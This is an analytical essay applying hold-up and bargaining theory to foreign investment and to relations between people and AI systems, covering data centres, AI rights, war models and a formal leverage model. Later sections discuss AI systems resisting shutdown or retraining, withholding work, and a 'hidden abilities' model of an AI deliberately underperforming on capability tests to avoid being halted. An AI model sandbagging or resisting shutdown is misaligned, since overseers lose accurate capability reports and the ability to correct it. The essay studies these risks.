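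In another set of games, the agent was a buyer that could invest before dealing with a pricing program. Opus and Sol invested only when they could name the price, and chose the best level of investment in all 768 decisions. The two smaller models in these games, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, lost money when they could name the price, Luna mostly because it offered far more than the program would have accepted. Bargaining weight is therefore worth less to an agent that misjudges the other side.

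The results come from two leading models playing a one-time game with known payoffs and few choices. Sol took part in every game between two agents, which means Opus never played against itself. Most of the 1,440 games repeat one strategic situation in different words, so they show that the behaviour is consistent, but not that it would occur in messier negotiations. The comparison with people also draws on two experiments with different instructions and incentives.

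Repeated dealings could change the result. *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Holdup Problem* studies a seller who makes a cooperative investment in every period. A fixed-price contract has no value to parties who deal only once, but combined with informal understandings, it can support higher investment between parties who deal repeatedly. In other cases, parties who deal repeatedly do better without a written contract. Yao and colleagues also note that reputation might make renegotiable contracts useful between agents.

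Neither experiment paired a person with an AI. A human seller might well reject an insulting offer, and an AI buyer that predicted this would have to offer more. If the reference-point account is right, though, the other side's sense of fairness helps protect people in ordinary contracts, and Yao and colleagues found no sign of that sense in either model.

### Hostages

A party that cannot rely on a court may ask for something valuable to hold. Oliver Williamson's 1983 article *Credible Commitments* compares this to the way medieval rulers exchanged hostages. A buyer that wants a supplier to build specialised equipment can give the supplier a hostage, which the buyer loses if it cancels its orders. The supplier then has a reason to believe the orders will come.

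The mine example shows how much a deposit can help the firm. In the fifth year, the country could produce 48 without the firm, so the firm would receive only 6 of the 60. Suppose that before the firm built the mine, the country had deposited 24 with a bank abroad, to be returned at the end if the two sides were still working together.

| Deposit | Firm's fallback | Country's fallback | Surplus | Firm receives | Country receives |
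|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48 | 12 | 6 | 54 |
| 24, which both sides lose if talks fail | 0 | 24 | 36 | 18 | 42 |
| 24, which goes to the firm if talks fail | 24 | 24 | 12 | 30 | 30 |

The deposit is twice as effective if the firm would receive it, because it lowers the country's fallback and also raises the firm's. A deposit of 24 is then enough to restore the firm's original 30 a year. But this arrangement also lets the firm hold up the country. With a deposit of 40, the firm could demand 46 in the fifth year, more than it had ever agreed to.

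Williamson advised choosing a hostage that matters a great deal to the giver and very little to the holder. A king who loves his two daughters equally should hand over the ugly one, because the other king is less likely to keep her. In the mine example, this means a deposit that neither side gets after a breakdown. The deposit would have to be 48 to give the firm its 30, but the firm would have no reason to cause a breakdown, since it couldn't collect the deposit.

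Partners can also hold each other hostage. Williamson's example was the Canadian oil industry, where refiners supplied one another's customers in different parts of the country. A company that cheated its partner in one region risked losing the supplies it needed from that partner in another. This arrangement needs no bank or court, but it lasts only while each partner depends on the other.

A deposit would not help the seller who is deciding whether to adapt a unit. If the seller would keep a deposit of 10 when talks fail, it can bargain for 10 more whether or not it adapts the unit, so adapting still brings in only an extra 6. Deposits suit investments that everyone can see, such as a mine, because the stronger side can hand over the deposit when the work is done.

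### Payment in advance

Paying the weaker side in advance reduces how much it has to recover in later talks, though it doesn't change either side's fallback if those talks fail. As the earlier examples showed, advance payment works only if the payer can see, or prove, that the work is being done.

Advance payment can also protect the seller's investment where courts award damages. In *Cadillac Contracts and Up-Front Payments*, Edlin (1994) considered contracts for the highest quality or quantity the buyer could want, with part of the price paid at the start. If the rest of the price is low, the seller will be the one who wants to deliver less. The seller then has to pay damages that leave the buyer as well off as under full delivery, so the seller keeps any further gain from its investment. To set these damages, the court has to know what full delivery would have been worth to the buyer.

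The rising side may not have enough to pay in advance. In the two-period example of a shift in power, its best believable offer was worth 1.1, and the declining side could get 1.2 by halting the shift. If the rising side could borrow 0.15 from an outsider and hand it over at once, the declining side would have 1.25 and both would be better off. But the lender would then have to collect the debt from a borrower that had become much stronger, which is the same problem the declining side had.

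A payer that later gains enough power can also take back an advance payment. Shares, for example, are worth only what their owner can still enforce against the people who run the company.

### Investing in steps

Gradual investment limits how much the weaker side can lose at once. If the seller adapted the unit in four steps of 2, and the buyer paid after each, a cheated seller would lose 2 instead of 8. But a buyer who knows which step is the last has no reason to pay for it, and the arrangement then fails from the last step back to the first, like a foreign investment with a known final year. Gradual investment helps more when each side expects another step.

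Che and Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, found another reason why time can help. In the standard model, the seller invests once and then the parties bargain. In theirs, the parties can keep investing until they agree on terms, and if they are patient enough, the hold-up problem need not cause underinvestment.

The 8/10/22 example shows how this could work. Suppose the seller has left the unit alone today, and both sides expect it to adapt the unit tomorrow if they have not yet made a deal. Tomorrow, the buyer would gain 11 and the seller 11 − 8 = 3, a total of 14. The original unit is worth only 10 today, so together they gain more by waiting, and the buyer will not buy it. The seller would have done better to adapt at once, because it now gets its 3 a day later. The buyer has a better fallback against a seller who holds back because it expects the seller to invest tomorrow.

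The parties must value tomorrow's money at more than five sevenths of today's, or they would settle for the original unit. The seller also needs a bargaining weight of at least four elevenths for its share to cover its cost. Even then, expectations can lead to the worse outcome. If both sides believe that the seller will never adapt, they settle on a price of 5 today, and a seller who adapted anyway would earn only 3. The mechanism also does not help a party whose investment is already complete and whose partner has no further use for it.

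### Allies

A firm may be able to recruit allies without the stronger side's consent, which a deposit requires. Lenders or customers who would lose money from a seizure have their own reasons to retaliate, and that threat lowers the country's fallback just as a deposit does. In return, the firm has to give these allies a share of the project.

Kennecott's alliances in Chile are the standard example of protecting an investment by involving parties the government doesn't want to antagonize, and insurance can work the same way. The World Bank's Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency insures foreign investors against political risks, so a government that causes a loss has to deal with an institution from which it may want to borrow. In 2000, the agency paid its first claim, $15 million to Enron for a cancelled power project in Indonesia, and the Indonesian government later agreed to reimburse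 it.

Enron's power project at Dabhol in India failed despite having powerful allies. American banks had lent to it, a US government agency had insured it, and senior American officials raised the dispute with Indian politicians. The state electricity board, which thought the power far too expensive, still stopped paying in 2001. Allies can make breaking a deal more damaging for the stronger side, but it will still break the deal if it gains enough by doing so.

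### Investment treaties

Investment treaties are meant to give a foreign firm the outside enforcer that host countries lack. Two states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and compensate them for expropriation, and usually let investors take disputes to international arbitrators. Most other states have agreed to enforce the arbitrators' awards, so a firm that wins can ask those states' courts to seize the losing government's commercial property.

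An arbitration award moves money from the country to the firm, so it changes both fallbacks. Suppose that in the mine's fifth year the firm would have an even chance of winning 24 if talks failed. Its fallback would rise by 12, the country's would fall by 12, and the firm would receive 18 in the negotiated deal. A treaty can therefore improve a firm's terms even if no one goes to arbitration. The firm would still get less than the original 30, because the outcome of arbitration is uncertain and the firm will accept worse terms to avoid it.

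West Germany and Pakistan signed the first modern bilateral investment treaty in 1959, but such treaties became common only in the 1990s. The United Nations' trade and development body counted 385 at the end of the 1980s and 1,857 at the end of the 1990s. Governments had largely stopped seizing foreign firms by the late 1970s, so treaties cannot be the main reason they stopped.

Economists have mostly asked whether treaties attract investment, as they should if investors believe in the protection. Eric Neumayer and Laura Spess reported in 2005 that developing countries that signed more treaties received more foreign investment. Other researchers found little or no effect. Countries that sign treaties often also become more welcoming to investors in other ways, which makes the effect of the treaties hard to isolate. Josef Brada, Zdenek Drabek and Ichiro Iwasaki combined the results of 74 studies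 in 2021 and concluded that the effect was too small to matter. This is weak support for treaties as a safeguard, though a treaty might protect firms that have already invested without attracting new ones.

Todd Allee and Clint Peinhardt (2011) found that investment treaties were associated with higher investment only in countries that investors had not taken to the World Bank's arbitration centre. Governments accused there of breaking their word attracted less investment afterwards, and those that lost attracted less still. If this is right, treaties restrain governments in large part because other investors learn from arbitration how a government behaves. That matters only to a government that still wants their money.

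Payment of an arbitration award depends on what the losing state owns abroad. Venezuela cancelled the gold concession of Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, in 2011, and five years later a tribunal awarded the company about $1.2 billion plus interest. Venezuela did not pay in full, but it owned the American oil refiner Citgo, and a US court ruled in 2018 that Crystallex could pursue shares in Citgo's parent company. In 2014, another tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia contested the award in the Dutch courts for more than a decade and has not paid.

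A state can also withdraw from a treaty, as Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela did when they left the World Bank's arbitration system between 2007 and 2012. Many treaties therefore include a clause that protects existing investments for ten or twenty years after a state leaves. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2016, but in 2022 a tribunal still ordered it to pay about €190 million to Rockhopper, a British company whose offshore oil project it had blocked. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 for reasons that concerned one of the arbitrators, not Italy's withdrawal.

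The dispute over the uranium company Somaïr showed how little a tribunal can do to physically enforce its orders. In September 2025, arbitrators ordered Niger not to sell the uranium stored at the mine. Two months later, a convoy carried a large part of it away. Because Niger had possession of the uranium, Orano could only protest and claim damages.

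## Who is the firm and who is the host when the models are applied to AI

Niger could take the uranium because the mine was on its territory and Orano had spent its money there long before. A bargain between people and AI may also depend on which side has sunk money and which side controls something the other needs. The models make opposite predictions depending on which side people are on.

People resemble the foreign firm if they hand over knowledge and infrastructure while AI systems, or the companies that own them, learn to do without people. They resemble the host country if it matters more that AI companies build data centres on land that states govern. A host can also lose leverage after a firm arrives, as Mexico did when foreign car makers built ties with local suppliers and dealers.

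Suppose, as in the example of the data-centre engineers, that people and the AI side together produce 100 a year, with equal bargaining weights and a fallback of 20 each, so that each side receives 50. Each way of casting people, as the firm or as the host, changes one of the two fallbacks.

| Role of people | What changes | People's fallback | AI side's fallback | People receive | People's leverage is greatest |
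|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | The AI side learns to do what people do | 20 | 60 | 30 | Before the AI side learns |
| Host | The AI side sinks money into data centres it cannot move | 20 | 0 | 60 | After construction |
| Host that becomes dependent | People come to rely on the AI side for revenue and services | −20 | 20 | 30 | When the AI side first seeks entry |

These changes could also happen together. The AI side's fallback would then be 40 and people's would be −20, and people would receive 20.

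### People as the firm

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their leverage without any AI system trying to take it from them. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought to function, so they eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. AI that replaces human work would remove this dependence on people and weaken the deliberate methods too. A strike does little harm to an employer who can use AI instead, and a boycott works only if the customers have money to spend.

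The need for people is still large. About 60 per cent of US GDP pays for labour, a share that has barely changed in over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. AI companies also depend on equipment that very few firms can make. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. These machines are a chokepoint, meaning an input that the other side needs and cannot get elsewhere.

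A steady labour share does not prove that people's leverage is steady. Under the outside option principle, the engineers' pay stayed the same until the owner's software could do half the work, then began to fall.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because a company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that did not. They also expect people to stop investing in skills before AI replaces them. Suppose training costs a worker 10 and raises her income by 3 a year for five years, for a net gain of 5. If she expects AI to take over the job after three years, the training brings in only 9, so she does not do it. Employers then have fewer skilled people to hire and more reason to use AI. This resembles the underinvestment in the hold-up model, but nobody is exploiting the worker. A guaranteed wage would help her only if the employer also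 had to keep her.

People might accept each step because they were getting richer. If total output grew tenfold while people's share fell from 50 to 10 per cent, they would have twice as much as before but less influence over what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems have outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

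No economy has come close enough to full automation to test this argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. People who still had leverage could interrupt that progress, for instance by refusing to let companies build data centres.

### People as the host

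The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 per cent of US GDP. It expects companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres. Much of this money will be sunk in particular places.

Writing on AI policy already applies Vernon's model by name to data centres and chip factories. Once a company has built one, the government can raise a tax it had promised to keep low, renegotiate access to land or power, or make new rules about where companies must store data. Writers who expect people to lose influence over AI tend to use other theories, such as those about oil states and the causes of war.

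So far, the most visible government action has been against unbuilt data centres. *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers* (Quaglione, 2026) reports that in July 2026 New York became the first state to enact a moratorium on new ones, and that local opposition has led to the cancellation of projects worth at least $85 billion over three years. Refusing new projects can hurt companies that need more computing capacity every year, but it does not show whether a host gains leverage once a data centre is finished. A better test would be a government imposing new costs on existing data centres. Spotlight PA (2026), a Pennsylvania news organisation, describes proposals in Washington to tax data centres in preparation for job losses from AI, and to make developers pay for their own power.

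A government can extract less from an operator that can move its assets abroad. Suppose a data centre earns 60 a year after running costs, and its chips could earn 40 a year in another country, allowing for the cost of moving them. The government can take at most 20 a year before the operator removes the chips. It could take up to 60 from a mine that earned the same but whose equipment was worthless elsewhere. Chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear, so the operator has to keep buying new ones and can install them in another country. A trained model is even easier to move, because its owner can copy the files abroad.

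*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and Nie, 2025) studies 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and concludes that a country may not control its local data centres if foreign companies run them. The US government could use its authority over American operators to regulate computing power already installed abroad, so a host may have to share its leverage with the operator's home government.

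### People as a host that comes to depend on the firm

La Porte, Indiana, a city of 22,000 people, offered Microsoft generous terms for a data-centre campus costing more than a billion dollars. According to Reason's *The New Stadium Scam Is a Server Farm*, the company received a 40-year tax abatement on equipment and a renewable exemption from state sales tax through 2068. It would pay $2.5 million over four years, roughly 30 per cent of what it would normally owe, and nothing after that. Local utilities would pay for the infrastructure.

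Vernon's model explains such terms as the result of many places competing for one investor, and predicts that the host will ask for more later. But La Porte's utilities will have sunk money too. If Microsoft left, other customers might have to pay for power lines that only a data centre needs, and the company could use this to resist new demands. *How Communities Are Bargaining With Big Tech Over Data Centers*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that communities now ask who will pay costs that appear after a project opens. Cheyenne, Wyoming's data-centre hub, has 21 facilities run by eight providers. Losing one provider would probably hurt Cheyenne less than losing Microsoft would hurt La Porte.

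If dependence grows after entry, local governments need to bargain hard at the start, and many are poorly placed to do so. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity* describes a secretive selection process that sets states and towns against each other. Officials rush through talks about power, permits and tax incentives, and often add community benefits only at the end. Spotlight PA reports that local officials largely have to negotiate with developers alone. Some state politicians are encouraging local governments to accept the projects. Maryland's energy office told counties to draw up "wish lists" for developers, and a candidate for governor of Ohio has proposed free electricity for towns that host data centres.

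*Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), covers 42 local ordinances and ballot measures on data centres, 33 of which passed in 2026. The sample is not exhaustive, but it suggests that local governments have only recently begun to set conditions. One person FAS quotes advises them to decide "up front" whether they want data centres, where, and on what terms, and to understand their taxes before offering incentives.

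Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, doubts that politicians can dictate where large new users of electricity will go. He compares such politicians to Adam Smith's "man of system", who thinks he can move people like chess pieces. The objection is most convincing when one state acts alone, because a developer can build in another. If many states imposed similar conditions, developers would have fewer places to go, just as foreign firms had fewer safe countries to invest in when many governments were seizing foreign-owned businesses.

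Whole countries can become dependent too. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares the concessions that Western oil companies held in the Middle East before nationalisation with deals in which companies sell governments "sovereign" AI, meaning data centres, cloud services and models that are supposed to give a country control over its own AI. But oil companies came for something in the country's ground, while AI companies offer to build something that they say any country can have. A country that buys AI is therefore partly in the position of a customer, with no resource like oil to withhold.

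Yew and colleagues argue that the seller may still be extracting something, such as data, and recommend measuring how much technology the country actually receives. In Vernon's model, that transfer determines whether the host gains leverage by learning. A country that rents a system it cannot build or run may only become more dependent on the seller.

### What the analogies leave out

A mining company that loses a mine can carry on elsewhere. Anaconda lost its copper mines in Chile but still had others in the United States. If humanity is the firm, it has nowhere else to operate, and its fallback is whatever it can keep while AI systems use the same land and energy.

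AI companies also acquired much of people's knowledge by training their systems on books, articles and websites written for other purposes, usually without asking the writers. In the obsolescing bargain, the firm starts with good terms and later loses them, but most of these writers never had any terms, and they can now withhold only their future work.

Neither side is a single party. Governments compete for data centres, which weakens people's position, but AI developers also compete for customers and sites, which strengthens it. People also train AI systems and can try to give them goals that do not conflict with human goals, whereas a mining company could not choose what its host government wanted. If this succeeded, people might have nothing to negotiate with the AI systems but would still have to bargain with their owners.

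### Bargaining with the owners of AI

Kulveit and colleagues note that debate often focuses on AI concentrating power among a few people, and argue that AI systems themselves might also gain power at people's expense. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus mainly on powerful people and organisations. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in money or can threaten those institutions' hold on power. Technology companies, for example, gave programmers high salaries and free meals because they badly needed their skills. AI that could replace most workers would remove the financial reason for such treatment. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then cut jobs from the bottom up.

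The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to improve ordinary people's lives less than their peers do. A government that gets its money from these resources has less reason to educate its citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect because it keeps improving and, unlike oil, does not run out. A government living on AI income would have less need to prepare for a time when it depended on its citizens' work again.

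Drago and Laine's argument shows a gap in the idea of people as the host. In the mine example, the country's yearly income rose from 30 to 54, but the model does not show who in the country received it. Drago and Laine cite political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109.

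A government that succeeded in taxing data centres heavily could weaken its own citizens' leverage, because it would rely less on taxing their wages. Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. A rise in the corporate share would be an ambiguous warning, because higher tax rates could also cause it.

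Norway has spread its oil wealth widely through a public fund worth more than $300,000 per person, but it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies avoided this. Drago and Laine put less trust in the threat of revolt, which Eibl and Hertog use to explain Oman's welfare spending. A government that gave in could later return to repression, and advanced AI would help it detect and defeat opponents.

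The evidence that oil harms political institutions is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that reliance on natural resources did not generally promote dictatorship. This weakens the comparison, but an oil state still needs soldiers, officials and at least some workers. Drago and Laine describe a government that could replace them all, and no past case shows how such a government would behave.

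### Bargaining with AI systems

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's theory of war to AI systems that have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as people. These systems would not need a state of their own, since many wars are civil wars. The model does not apply to far stronger systems, which could win while losing so little that they would have no reason to bargain.

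Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of what they are dividing. If both believe they have a 50 per cent chance of winning, each expects to get 0.4 of the original total from fighting, and an even split is better for both. If each believes its own chance is 70 per cent, each expects 0.56, and no division can give both that much. He thinks such misjudgements are likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and the two sides have never fought. People might also refuse to take AI seriously as an opponent.

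Even if people and an AI agreed about the odds, people could not trust the AI to keep a bargain while it was growing stronger. Goldstein points out that training with more data and computing power makes AI more capable, that new abilities can appear suddenly, and that AI can help to improve AI. As in Powell's account, sudden gains are more dangerous than gradual ones.

Some disputes would be about power itself, like Stalin's demand for the Finnish islands. AI systems that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would people who let AI systems improve themselves even a little. Goldstein therefore doubts that either dispute has an easy compromise.

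One of his proposals is to cap improvements in AI abilities. If the AI side could not become much stronger, people would have less reason to fear the terms of later bargains. But every leading developer and government would have to observe the cap. Each would gain by breaking it while the others complied, so people would need to solve a commitment problem among themselves before they could solve the one with AI.

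### When people break their word

At present, the AI system is the party that cannot rely on a promise. Suppose a company offers an AI system some computing time for its own purposes if it designs a drug. Once the company has the design, it can switch the system off. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law treats AI systems as the property of the companies that create them, so the system could not enforce the deal. If it had goals of its own and foresaw this, it would have reason to hold back its work, like the seller who did not adapt the unit.

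Salib and Goldstein argue that the danger goes beyond lost work, because a company has strong reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and the system has reason to resist. They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. A legal right not to be shut down arbitrarily would not solve the problem. People would lose roughly as much from it as the AI system gained, so the system would expect them to withdraw it later.

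Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But many small trades would give each side something to lose. They think people could have something to sell for a long time, perhaps even if AI became better at every task.

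In the simplest example, two sides can trade up to three times. Each trade gives each side 4, for a total of 12 each. A side that attacks a peaceful partner gets 10 and leaves the partner with nothing, and if both attack, each gets 2. Neither side gains by attacking if it expects peace, but a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. Peace and war are therefore both stable, and each side needs a way to convince the other that it intends peace.

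This result holds only if a side that attacks ends up with 10 in total, however late it attacks. If a side could keep the 8 it had earned from two trades and then win 10 by attacking, it would end up with 18 instead of 12. Both sides would plan to attack in the last round, and the agreement would then fail in the earlier rounds too, as with a foreign investment that has a known final year. Trade with no known last round could avoid this.

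Governments could also make AI systems' property worthless by taxing it heavily. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies cannot vote either, yet few governments tax them so heavily, because that would destroy the benefits of trade. But the foreign firms that governments seized in the 1960s and 1970s also had contracts and could own property, although such seizures later became rare.

Rights could also make AI more dangerous, and Salib and Goldstein set out three conditions under which this would happen. The AI must already be moderately powerful, so that people cannot reliably control it but it still has something to lose in a conflict. It must be able to use its rights to gain more power. It must also gain so much power that it neither fears a conflict with people any longer nor benefits from trading with them. Peace would then have given the AI time to prepare, and people would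 have lost their earlier chance of winning.

They still think rights would reduce the risk overall, because in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights attacks anyway. If developers could train such a system to remain peaceful without rights, giving it the means to accumulate wealth might create a new danger.

Salib and Goldstein would rather grant the rights too early than too late. Granting them while people could still simply exploit AI systems would mean giving up an advantage, which would show that people meant to cooperate. They would not grant rights to privacy, reproduction or self-improvement, and they would attach duties to the rest. AI systems might have to report how they used computing power, and the law could forbid them to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence. Fines would depend on how far a violation helped the system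 escape control, because the violation might do no immediate harm. A fine would deter only a system that still valued what people could take from it, so Salib and Goldstein also want people to keep some physical means of penalizing AI systems. They suggest an off-switch that works some of the time, or a way to cripple production of the most advanced chips in an emergency.

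## A bargaining model of human leverage over AI

If people have an off-switch that works some of the time, an AI system stands to lose a lot from conflict. How large that loss has to be depends on how much the system still needs people. Mohseni combines these two factors in a model to work out when an agreement would leave people better off than they were before AI.

### The payoffs

People and the AI side divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share $x$ and the AI side gets the rest. People's payoff is

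$$u_H(x) = 1 - e^{-sx},$$

where $s$ is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and $s$ was 1, so their payoff was $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 0.632. AI raises $s$, so people need fewer resources to live as well as before. If $s$ is 4, a quarter is enough. Mohseni writes $x_h$ for the share people need, and with this formula it equals $1/s$.

The AI side pursues a goal of its own. Its capability, $\kappa$, is how much it achieves towards that goal with each unit of resources, provided people get a minimum share, enough to sustain the human labour, institutions and infrastructure it uses. Below that minimum, it achieves only a fraction $\theta$ as much per unit, and $\theta$ measures its independence. If people get a share $x$ at or above the minimum, the AI side's output is $\kappa(1-x)$. If they get nothing, it is $\kappa\theta$.

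Alignment, $\alpha$, is the weight the AI side puts on people's payoff. The AI side's own payoff is

$$u_A = (1-\alpha) \times \text{output} + \alpha\, u_H(x).$$

An AI side with an alignment of 0 is indifferent to people, and one with an alignment of 1 cares about nothing else.

If bargaining fails, people lose a fraction $\delta$ of the payoff they had before AI, and the AI side loses $\gamma$, a fraction of the most it could ever produce. If $\delta$ is 0.5, people are left with 0.316. With $s$ at 4, a tenth of the resources would give them 0.33, so they would do better to accept a tenth than to let bargaining fail. The AI side would also gain from this agreement, but people would be only about half as well off as before AI.

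### The limit on independence

Suppose the AI side is indifferent to people and loses nothing in a breakdown. It can produce $\kappa\theta$ without people, and $\kappa(1-x)$ if it leaves them a share $x$ and they cooperate. It gains from cooperating only if $1-x$ is greater than $\theta$, which means that it will leave people less than $1-\theta$. People are better off than before AI only if they get more than $x_h$. Both can happen only if

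$$\theta < 1 - x_h.$$

If $s$ is 4, people need a quarter of the resources and the limit on the AI side's independence is 0.75, provided that sustaining human labour takes no more than that quarter. An AI side with an independence of 0.6 would leave people up to 40 per cent of the resources. At 0.8, it would leave them at most 20 per cent, which is less than they need.

If people can also impose a loss of $\gamma$ per unit of capability, the AI side's fallback drops to $\kappa(\theta-\gamma)$. It will then accept any share for people below $1-\theta+\gamma$, so people's two sources of leverage add up. At an independence of 0.8, a $\gamma$ of 0.1 would be enough, because 0.2 + 0.1 is more than 0.25. At full independence, $\gamma$ alone has to exceed 0.25, so people would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of what the AI side could produce. If the most they could destroy was 10,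 this would be possible at a capability of 30 but not at 50. Even if they managed it, the AI side would be better off without them, so the relationship would no longer benefit both sides.

The limit of 0.75 shows when a good agreement is possible, but people may lose out well below it. The next table uses the bargaining formula, with $s = 4$ and $\gamma = 0$, to find the level of independence above which people end up worse off than before AI.

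| AI side's bargaining weight | People's fallback is as good as before AI | Fallback is half as good | Fallback is a fifth as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.11 | worse off at any independence |

An AI with strong bargaining power can thus leave people worse off than they were before AI, even while it depends on them entirely. As its bargaining weight approaches 1, it pays them only the greater of their fallback and the minimum that keeps them working.

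Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. The condition on independence held in 62 per cent of them, but an indifferent AI side left people better off in only 37 per cent. The AI side's bargaining weight accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not estimates of how likely either outcome is.

### What the model assumes

Capability does not appear in the condition, because a more capable AI side produces proportionately more both with people and without them. The prediction that people will lose their leverage therefore depends on Mohseni's assumption that independence grows with capability. Mohseni also assumes that more capable AI will have a higher bargaining weight and lose relatively less from conflict, and that people will lose more from it. None of these assumptions follows from the model.

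Full independence would require AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. Mohseni accepts that this might never happen if new tasks for people keep appearing as machines take over old ones, a process the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have described. The preprint doesn't estimate how independent AI systems are today, so the model cannot show how close people are to the limit.

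The bargaining formula is also an assumption. Nash's usual justification for it does not cover this model, because output jumps when people receive the minimum share. The limit on independence does not depend on the formula, but the numbers in the table do.

### How much alignment people would need

Once the AI side is fully independent and people cannot hurt it, only its alignment can leave them better off than before AI. Suppose that it also has all the bargaining weight, so it chooses whatever division it likes best. Giving people slightly more than a quarter costs it $(1-\alpha)\kappa$ per unit of resources in output and gains it $\alpha$ times the increase in people's payoff. At a quarter, with $s$ at 4, people's payoff rises by $4/e$, or about 1.47, per unit. The AI side will go beyond a quarter only if $1.47\alpha$ is greater than $(1-\alpha)\kappa$, which requires

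$$\alpha > \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + 1.47}.$$

Mohseni also derives a lower bound that holds for any bargaining weight.

| Capability $\kappa$ | Alignment required if the AI side has all the weight | Least alignment required at any weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

A figure such as 0.87 has no meaning by itself, because it depends on the units used for the two payoffs. The trend towards 1 holds in any fixed units.

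Training may also produce an AI that cares about something that only partly tracks people's welfare, such as their reported satisfaction. If this measure changes half as much as their actual payoff, an AI with an alignment of 0.9 would bargain like one with an alignment of 0.82.

The trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as capability grows, another unit of resources becomes increasingly valuable to the AI side relative to its value to people. In the runs that made this assumption, 42 per cent of the parameter combinations required an alignment of 0.9 or more, compared with none in the runs where the value of the AI's goal did not grow with capability.

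### Halting the transition

People might stop AI development before they lose their leverage. Suppose the AI side has a capability of 2 and depends on people completely, both sides have equal weights, $s$ is 4, and people's fallback is half as good as their position before AI. Under the formula, people get about 40 per cent of the resources and a payoff of 0.80, and the AI side produces 1.2. If development continues, the AI side will have a capability of 100, full independence and all the bargaining weight, and $s$ will be 10. People will then get only their fallback, which will have fallen to 0.13, so they are better off stopping development and keeping the 0.80.

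Both sides lose a lot from the halt. If $s$ were 10, people could get a payoff of 0.82 with 17 per cent of the resources, and the AI side would produce 83 instead of 1.2. A binding promise of 17 per cent would therefore prevent the halt, but people face the usual commitment problem that a party that is becoming stronger has trouble binding itself to its promises.

Moderate alignment can make an unnecessary halt more likely. In Mohseni's example, which covers many combinations of later independence and bargaining weight, people halt at a loss to both sides in 65 per cent of combinations when the AI is indifferent and in 86 per cent when its alignment is 0.8. These halts disappear only once alignment passes about 0.995. At 0.8, the AI side leaves people all the resources while its capability is low, because people benefit a lot and the AI side gives up little output. By halting, people keep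 this favourable agreement. Generous treatment by a weak AI is therefore poor evidence of how a much more capable one with the same alignment would behave.

### Hidden abilities

People also have to know when to halt. Mohseni considers AIs that can deliberately do badly on a test of their ability. Suppose a highly capable AI gains 10 if people let it continue, loses 2 by hiding its ability, and the testers catch it half the time. If it is open about its ability, people halt it and it gains nothing. If it hides its ability, it gains an average of 5 − 2 = 3, so it hides. The testers would have to detect more than 80 per cent of such attempts to remove the incentive.

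An aligned AI has the same incentive if it values continuing, and it may also expect people to benefit if it does. When testers catch an AI hiding its ability, they learn that it is capable but not whether it is misaligned. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2025 that people can make language models deliberately underperform on capability tests. This shows that models can hide abilities, but not that they would choose to do so to avoid a halt.

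The result requires people to trust a low score. Suppose they gain 1 from letting a weak AI continue and lose an average of 4 from letting a highly capable one continue. If testers detect half the attempts to hide ability, trusting low scores is worthwhile only if no more than a third of AIs are highly capable. The model's test measures only ability. If people could also verify alignment and would let aligned AIs continue, an aligned AI would have less reason to hide its ability.

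### Chokepoints and competition

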